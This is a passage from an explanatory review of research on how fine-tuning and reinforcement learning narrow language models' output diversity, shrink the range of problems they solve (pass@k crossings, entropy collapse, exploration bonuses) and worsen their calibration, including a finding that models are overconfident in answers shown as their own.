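Variety in wording often moved in the opposite direction from variety in meaning, as it did in the short fiction described earlier. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.24 to 0.74, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.41 to 0.09. Some of the rise may occur only because a fine-tuned model repeats itself less within an answer.

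On PRISM, however, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, with a contradiction score of 1.04. The Instruct model's score was 0.95, down from 1.09 in the base model. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model was presenting several defensible views or was just incoherent.

### Which stage narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues are plainly right that the Think line lost its variety at SFT. They describe the Instruct line as losing its variety at DPO, but their averages show a larger loss at SFT (38 points) than at DPO (23 points). SFT also removed more than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks. On HumanEval, SFT removed 73 points and DPO removed 4, while on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program will do, SFT removed 9 and DPO removed 63. DPO did remove more from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had so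 little left to lose.

The figure of 38 points covers two rounds of SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had kept only 38% of the original variety at that point, and Instruct's SFT brought the level back up to 62%. This second round therefore made the answers more varied on average, although they became less varied on two of the tasks.

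Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data, and advise developers who want variety to draw their training examples from several models rather than one or two. The advice is sensible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. The two sets of examples also differ in subject and format, and further training on almost any new material might restore some variety to a model that had lost it. A better test would train the same base model on two sets that differ only in how many models wrote them.

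Reinforcement learning had small, inconsistent effects overall. It raised variety by 4 points in the Think model and lowered it by 5 in the Instruct model, but each figure comes from a single finished model, so these changes may not mean much. Variety changed much more on some individual tasks. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

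RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning is harmless when no other fine-tuning precedes it, because most of these models had barely changed from the base model and so would be expected to keep most of its variety. They got 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

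One RL-Zero model, trained for longer with rewards for working code, solved 67% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from about 2%. Its answers overall were as far apart as the base model's, but its correct programs were closer together, with an average distance of 0.07 instead of 0.12. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Across all tasks, the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one rewarded for code kept 88%.

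These results all come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, sampled at one temperature. Some of the evidence below suggests that larger models may behave differently. The training data of the Think and Instruct lines also overlapped with six of the 15 tests, including HumanEval and both sets of competition mathematics, but the patterns on those six were similar to those on the other nine.

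### Lost errors and lost answers

Karouzos and colleagues report that narrowing among correct answers accounts for anywhere from under 10% of the loss of diversity on HumanEval to 83% on IFEval, but these shares are rougher than they appear. For the finished Think model, dividing their published average drop among correct answers by the average drop among all answers gives about 70% on the mathematics sets, where they report 57 to 64%, and 65% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, where they report 38%. They also give the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Either figure means that the base model wrote few working programs whose variety could be measured.

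These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern. On GSM8K, the average distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 in the base model to 0.050 in Think, so the loss of diversity did not come only from removing mistakes. But the base model's correct answers already varied little. About half of its 16 answers to a typical problem were right, and they amounted to 1.7 effective answers, compared with 1.3 for Think's 15 or so correct answers.

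Embeddings may be a poor way to compare programs, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of the code, using a score that is 0 for identical programs and 1 for programs with no parts in common. Among correct MBPP programs, the average score fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. Fine-tuning thus reduced the variety of valid solutions much more on MBPP than on HumanEval, although both are sets of short Python exercises.

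The narrowing has a practical cost even in mathematics. Taking the most common of 16 final answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think had much less room to improve, of course. A fairer comparison uses two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right at the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model with its reasoning switched off, whose correct answers were half as varied. (Whether training on reasoning also reduces the number of problems a model can ever solve is a separate question.)

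### Switching off the reasoning

The Think and Instruct lines differ in format as well as data, and writing out a long argument might itself lead a model to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer immediately. They compared these answers with Think's ordinary output after removing its reasoning.

On GSM8K mathematics problems, the share of correct answers dropped from 93% with reasoning to about 75% without it, but the average distance between answers barely changed (0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without). Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights and that switching to direct answers does not reverse it on any task.

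Their own results for summaries contradict the claim that no variety came back when the model stopped reasoning. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. On two sets of news articles, it rose by more than 80%. The summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred the TL;DR summaries to a reference summary 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have been bad summaries.

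The figure for stories also rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that planning a story pushes the model towards a standard plot. If so, format has a real effect, though a small one compared with the base model's 0.54.

### Fewer choices at each token

Yang and colleagues used the branching factor to measure how many choices a model has as it writes, whereas embedding distances compare finished answers. They found the two-to-five-fold difference between base and fine-tuned models mentioned earlier by testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing tasks with banned words, and strings of random characters.

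The difference was often greatest in the first few words, where a base model might have a branching factor of about 12 and its fine-tuned version about 1.2. A model that picks one token 95% of the time and another 5% of the time has a factor of about 1.2. A base model that receives a question may answer it, add a second question or continue as if the text were a web page, and the first few words usually determine which. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer, so some of the lost choices were continuations that did not answer the question.

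Fine-tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did, but the size of its effect varied a lot. On random strings, the base model's branching factor was up to ten times the fine-tuned model's. The effect was weakest overall in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. If Olmo 3 is similar, the results of Karouzos and colleagues may understate the effect of fine-tuning in other model families, though the two studies measure different things.

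Yang and colleagues also measured how much each fine-tuning stage reduced the branching factor in story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 26%, compared with 15% for SFT. In models from the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and adding either DPO or PPO lowered it only to 2.17. Adding a version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest answers lowered it less.

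These results suggest that rewards are not the only cause of lost diversity. SFT uses no reward, yet it caused the largest fall in two of these three cases and in both of the Olmo 3 lines that used it. This is probably because SFT examples are much narrower than web text, since they all show one kind of author answering one kind of request. Typicality bias and the size of β may matter a great deal at later stages, but much of the diversity has already been lost by then.

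Fine-tuning causes only part of the narrowing. The branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, even in base models and on random strings. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and fine-tuned models. Models evidently become more predictable as the context fills with their own output. Fine-tuning lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

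When Yang and colleagues told models in the middle of a task that an unexpected event had spoiled part of their plan, the models' branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible continuations) rose. The rise was smaller in more heavily fine-tuned models.

A low branching factor also makes sampling settings less important. On a set of science questions, Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped removing unlikely tokens. The accuracy of the Llama 3 base model with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 63.5%, while that of its fine-tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Fine-tuning reduced the loss of accuracy less in smaller models. The accuracy of a base model with 8 billion parameters fell from 54% to 37%, and that of its fine-tuned version fell from 63% to 50.5%.

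### Opening words and chat templates

Yang and colleagues suspect that a base model already contains low-diversity continuations, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to start responses in a style that leads to them, for instance with "Sure".

In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote answers with occasional help from a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model gave a low probability to even its most likely next token. Most of these words came early in the answer. With this help, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly on ordinary user requests and more slowly on exam questions.

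The result fits Jozdien's claim about contexts fairly well. A few words in an assistant's voice are strong evidence that the text is an assistant's reply, and if a base model treats them that way, it will continue the text as an assistant would. The base model's weights were unchanged, so it must already have been able to produce the narrow range of answers.

The small model made the choices about which the base model was least certain, so the procedure may have removed some of the variety directly rather than through its effect on later words. Fine-tuning may also do more than supply assistant-style words, even if those words are enough to narrow a base model. The experiment did not test whether a fine-tuned model given an unusual opening is as varied afterward as the base model, as it should be if fine-tuning only changes the opening.

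The chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, raises a similar problem. *The price of format* (Yun et al., 2025) found that these templates themselves reduce output diversity. A fine-tuned model has seen the markers before a very large number of assistant replies, so they identify the context even more clearly than "Sure" does.

Yang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models the official templates, so their two-to-five-fold reduction combines the effects of the training and the templates. The figures don't show how much each contributed. This hardly matters to ordinary chatbot users, because the template is always there. It does matter when asking whether the model can still give the other answers, because a programmer can remove the template but not the training.

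### More variety among good answers

The contrary evidence partly reflects disagreement over which outputs to count. Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the diversity and quality of LLM generated content*, looked only at high-quality outputs and found that preference-tuned models were more diverse. Karouzos and colleagues, who took their measure of program structure from that paper, mostly found the opposite when they compared correct answers.

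A fine-tuned model can give more distinct good answers than its base model even if its good answers differ less from each other on average. Suppose a base model writes 16 answers, of which two are good and very different from each other, while a fine-tuned model writes 16 good answers of three kinds. The average distance between good answers is greater for the base model, but the fine-tuned model gives three kinds of good answer and the base model only two. Fine-tuning's advantage in the number of distinct good answers grows as the base model fails more often, so it is larger on hard programming tasks, where a base model may produce nothing that works, than on easier tasks, where a base model already gets half its answers right.

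The distance between good answers may be the better measure for a writer who wants forty ideas and is willing to read four hundred. Most people read only one or two answers, so a base model's rare successes are of little use to them.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From distributional to Overton pluralism*, raise a different objection. According to Yang and colleagues, they found that fine-tuned models gather information into longer, more standardised responses, and argue that these preserve the base model's useful behaviour. If a base model gives one argument about rent control in each answer and a fine-tuned model gives all the main arguments every time, the answers become more alike but each reader learns more. This is a good defence of similar answers in explanations and advice, but it doesn't apply to stories, because one story can't combine many different plots.

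### Fine-tuning on human answers

Skobelev and colleagues compared the variety of models' output with that of people, instead of with a base model, and found that SFT on human answers moved models towards the human level. The experiments show that SFT doesn't always reduce a model's variety further, but they don't show what it does to a base model, because developers had already fine-tuned all four models.

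The surveys were the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the international World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed options. Skobelev and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with that group's real answers for more than 34,000 combinations of group and question. The three models whose answers started out too uniform were worst on the World Values Survey, where their answers matched each other two to three times as often as people's did.

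After about 3,000 training examples, the median matching rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model on every survey. It remained close when compared only with people whose answers had not appeared in training. The models' answer distributions also moved closer to the human ones, which the matching rate alone doesn't measure. The median share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%.

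Training on fewer examples could give worse results than no training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's answers to the General Social Survey matched each other almost exactly as often as people's did. After a small amount of training, they matched 2.2 times as often as people's, and the model recovered only with more data. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples of its own could well be using an amount of data that makes the results worse.

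For the programs, Skobelev and colleagues used accepted solutions from CodeNet, a collection of answers to programming exercises. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level. The comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax, and before fine-tuning, one of the models wrote enough valid programs for only 986 of the 2,647 problems.

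They also trained 10,000 very small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Here too, errors occurred in both directions. Models that started from random weights were too varied only when trained on the least data, and most of those trained on more data were too uniform. Models that started with a strong preference for a few common tokens, which is more like fine-tuning an existing model, did much worse at first. After training on 500 sequences, their choices of the next token matched each other about four and a half times as often as choices drawn from the language itself, and they needed far more data to get near the true rate.

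## Reasoning training and the range of problems solved

Mathematics and programming allow a more precise test of lost variety than stories do, because a program can check the answers and nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. If training removes the only way a model had of solving a problem, the model will fail on that problem no matter how many times a researcher samples it.

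Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, A scores 5% and B scores 60%. Their scores are about equal at 18 attempts, and at 64 A reaches 96% while B stays at 60%. B is the better choice for someone who asks once, but A is better for a programmer who can generate 64 answers and check them with a reliable test suite.

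### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR without SFT. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Results were similar on programming tasks and questions about mathematical figures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

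In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms and got much the same result from each.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as its own more typical answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on that stronger model's worked answers, scored well above its base model at every k.

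Dang and colleagues, who attribute narrowing in reasoning to SFT, had already observed that pass@k fell after RLVR. Yue and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* (2025) among studies suggesting that behaviors such as rechecking a step come from the base model rather than from reinforcement learning.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing evidently doesn't explain the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to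 support a firm conclusion. Base models also caught up with trained models on programming problems, where answers are hard to guess because a program must pass a set of tests.

A related objection is that checking only final answers gives credit for bad reasoning. According to Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR improves the validity of the reasoning itself. This is compatible with the hand checks, which tested whether a model ever reasoned validly about a problem, not how often.

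### How entropy collapses during training

Sinha and colleagues describe a cycle in which common answers get more reinforcement, and this cycle also affects individual tokens. RLVR raises the scores of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the scores of tokens in answers with a negative one. Tokens that were already likely appear in most of the correct answers, so they receive most of the increases and entropy falls. Once every answer sampled for a problem gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

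Researchers call the result entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents it in one training run, where a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall to a covariance. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the scores that go into softmax, the entropy of the next token changes by approximately:

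$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p}\bigl(\log p,\ \Delta z\bigr)$$

If training mostly raises the scores of likely tokens, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% have an entropy of 0.72 bits. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.69 bits, while raising the rare token's score by the same amount increases it to 0.75. Rewarding a rare success therefore raises entropy. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout, so rare successes did not offset the effect of common ones.

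They also fitted a relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ on test problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. With invented values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, performance rises from 53% to 64% as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, and to 70% when entropy reaches zero. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the maximum performance is $b - a$. Most of the entropy disappears early in training, which would explain why such runs stop improving.

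The relation describes runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up, so it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues from a similar derivation that entropy collapses by default once positive advantages dominate training. It also argues from this derivation that an algorithm could in theory choose which advantages to learn from so that entropy holds steady while reward rises. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance is best at an intermediate level of entropy.

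Higher entropy is not always better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that their entropy does not predict their ranking. One method reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the MATH500 problems.

Low entropy does not fully explain why a trained model fails on some problems that its base model can solve. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. One would expect this if training had changed which answers were likely, since raising the temperature can't undo a change in ranking.

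### Protecting and rewarding rare answers

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that restrict updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of a training library's documentation, reports average scores over seven mathematics tests. Compared with ordinary GRPO, KL-Cov raised the average from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, the larger model scored 36.8% with KL-Cov, up from 21.8%. Clip-Cov helped somewhat less, and both models did slightly worse with it on one of the seven tests.

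These gains are in accuracy, not in the range of problems a model can solve, and the methods can also make accuracy collapse. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and because almost all of them were wrong, the model had little to learn from.

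An ordinary KL penalty seems to offer little protection. When Yue and colleagues added one with a β of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. The implementation may matter. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the way GRPO normally adds the penalty gives a biased gradient, so training does not optimise the textbook objective.

Exploration bonuses are a more direct remedy because they reward the model for giving unusual answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, began by comparing all the answers sampled during an RLVR run with the same number sampled from the unchanged starting model. The training run solved problems faster at first, but eventually it had solved fewer in total than the starting model.

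The model also tried fewer different final answers on problems it had not yet solved. It had received no reward on those problems, so if training on one problem did not affect the others, it would have kept its original range of answers to them. The narrowing on solved problems must therefore have spread to the unsolved ones. The same kind of spreading was suggested by janus's stories, and Song and colleagues could measure it by counting different answers.

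Their bonus depends on $N$, the number of times the model has already given a final answer $a$ to a question $x$:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

A final answer earns a bonus of 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. Counting repeats of final answers is practical because even a large sample contained fewer than 50 different ones per question on average, whereas the number of possible written solutions is enormous.

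With the plain bonus, the model solved more of the training problems but did not reliably do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus sent the model back to answers already found to be wrong. They therefore subtracted a constant, such as 0.5, from the bonus, so that an answer earns a bonus only until its fourth appearance and then incurs a penalty. A second method penalises repeated answers within the same batch. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, both methods beat GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32, averaged over three runs.

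That comparison is with GRPO rather than the base model, and k = 32 is below the point where many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed. The result shows that a bonus can slow the loss, but not that it prevents it. The bonus also ignores the method, so a second proof that reaches the same number counts as a repeat. A developer who wants several valid methods needs something more like Sinha and colleagues' correction, with a finer definition of an outcome.

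### Evidence of new abilities

RLVR has difficulty improving a model on problems the model almost never solves. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time, and without a correct answer there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument against standard training and proposes training on an ordered sequence of problems to address this.

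RLVR can make some problems newly solvable even when the total number of solvable problems falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, a fair number of these became solvable, while a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. When the researchers limited updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

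The paper's claim that the newly solved problems were entirely beyond the base model's reach is too strong. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a second batch of 256 attempts would have a 40% chance of success without any training. Gains count as new only if they exceed what a second batch from the base model would produce. The result for restricted updates is more convincing because it compares whole test sets, not problems chosen because the base model failed them.

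Whether reasoning training produces new abilities also depends on what counts as "new". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long argument shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. Improving each step to 95% raises this to 36%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new steps. Yue and colleagues would call this sharpening, though a user would reasonably call it a new ability.

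Evidence from inside models is suggestive at best. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of training but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviours that RLVR created, but they could also be behaviours that the base model already had and rarely used.

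### Which crossings are real

Yang provides the most careful test so far of whether the pass@k curves cross. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of k are calculated from the same answers, so an apparent crossing can be noise. Yang therefore requires evidence, at 95% confidence over the whole curve, that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger k.

Of nine published models tested at the usual length limits, only one showed a statistically significant loss. It did so narrowly, and the loss was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. For the four models from Yue and colleagues' study, the curves all crossed visibly between k = 25 and k = 74. This is consistent with what Yue and colleagues reported, but a thousand problems were too few to confirm small losses.

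The length limit affected whether the curves crossed. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out of space on 12% of its answers and its base model on 31%, and the checker marked unfinished answers wrong. The curves did not cross at that limit but did at 32,000 tokens, because the base model could finish its answers. Yang then tested four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems screened for overlap with DeepScaleR's training set.

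| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

ProRL matters most here because its developers had argued that long training across many subjects extends what a model can solve, yet it still fell behind its base model on these problems. The larger models are evidence against a general rule that RLVR shrinks the range of problems solved, though their base models might overtake them beyond 128 attempts.

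The losses come from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR failed to solve 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and it solved about a dozen that the base model had not. Difficulty alone does not explain which problems were lost. The base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. For nine problems that ProRL kept failing in an earlier test, Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution written by the base model. The first 128 tokens never helped. Even 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, led to the right answer only 17% of the time. So the trained model's failures were not only due to starting solutions incorrectly.

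Developers may be able to prevent some of these losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally, and attributes most of the method's advantage to this protection.

Yang also trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in different ways and sampled up to 4,096 answers per problem on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did with all 4,096. Only one of the four met Yang's standard for a confirmed crossing. A version trained by SFT on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finally solved 24 more problems, although its gain at one attempt was about half as large as GRPO's.

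The SFT version learned from outside solutions, as a distilled model does, while the GRPO versions had only their own attempts to learn from. The SFT version is also a counterexample to the view that SFT necessarily narrows reasoning. In a separate test, SFT cut the number of different final answers per problem from the base model's 18.2 to 8.6, and GRPO cut it to about 4. The SFT model could still solve more problems than the base model because most of the answers it had dropped were wrong.

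## Whether fine-tuned models know how likely they are to be right

When reasoning training left a model unable to solve a problem it could solve before, the model usually repeated the same wrong answer. Anyone who took that agreement as a sign of confidence would have been badly misled. Other kinds of fine-tuning can have a similar effect, because they often raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy.

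### Base models and early chatbots

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to base models built by Anthropic and recorded the probability the models assigned to each option's letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, including TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

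These results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. So even before any fine-tuning, the models were biased against rejecting all the answers offered.

In a brief extra experiment, models trained with RLHF from the same base models were poorly calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same contrast on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but fine-tuning made the match much worse. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so the model's confidence changed without a similar change in its knowledge.

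In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked fine-tuned models to state their confidence as a percentage, either for a single guess or for the best of four guesses. Most of the five chat models they tested did not reveal token probabilities, so they compared the stated confidence with how often the most common answer appeared in ten sampled answers to each question. The table gives the expected calibration error for GPT-4.

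| Test | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better in every case, and on the two harder tests most of the improvement came from asking the model for alternative answers. The method was less reliable in other models. Claude 1's error on SciQ rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it stated a percentage for one guess. Stated percentages halved Llama-2-70B-Chat's error on trivia but were a worse guide to which answers a user should discard.

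These results fit Wagner and Abend's view that stated confidence is the fairer test of a model built to give its best answer. But Tian and colleagues did not ask the base models for percentages, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning made stated confidence better or worse.

### Current base models and their fine-tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned versions answered MMLU questions both with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of the template from that of the training. These are the averages over the six pairs:

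| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Fine-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points, or 15.8 with the template. Calibration error more than tripled. The Brier score also got worse, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

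The size of the effect varied greatly. The error of the largest Llama model rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while that of the smallest Gemma model rose from 0.062 to 0.421. This Gemma model got 58% of the questions right, so its error was about what it would have been if the model had been completely certain of every answer. (The paper describes the error as covering all four options, but values this high seem to fit only the chosen one.)

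The difference remained when models stated their confidence as percentages. The average error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for fine-tuned models with the template, both much higher than with token probabilities. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the tasks differed, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model's confidence in its best guess can be realistic even when its confidence in the wrong alternatives is too high.

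Fine-tuning also affects confidence in languages that are unlikely to appear in the training examples. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models and tested them on translated multiple-choice questions. On GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages, training on the OpenHermes dataset raised Gemma2-2B's calibration error from 0.05 to 0.32 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.02 to 0.07. In Yoruba, which was absent from the training examples, the models became more confident but no more accurate. The paper describes the loss of calibration as general, but Mistral-7B's average error fell from 0.15 to 0.13 on MMLU-ProX, a test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question.

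Fine-tuning can make a model more confident without any knowledge to support it, as happened when Pythia, a family of open base models, was fine-tuned to make Dolly. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether both could tell if sentences from biomedical abstracts claimed a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. All the models did about as well as chance or slightly worse. Calibration error was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly at 7 billion parameters, and 0.15 and 0.56 at 12 billion.

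Pythia's low calibration error is unimpressive, because the model spread its probability almost evenly over the four options. Dolly was no more accurate but assigned much higher probability to its answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions on three measures of confidence, and that their confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for calibration in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after fine-tuning. Since both studies used Qwen3, differences in how developers trained the models are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The questions, the prompts or how the studies measured confidence must account for much of it.

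### Confidence in a model's own answers

Because the chat template made calibration worse, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed a fine-tuned model a question and an answer, then asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

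Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when researchers measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings such as "very high". In GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics and on questions without listed options.

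On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers repeated this for all four options. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers appeared in the user's turn, and from 198% to 315% when they appeared in the assistant's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite effect.

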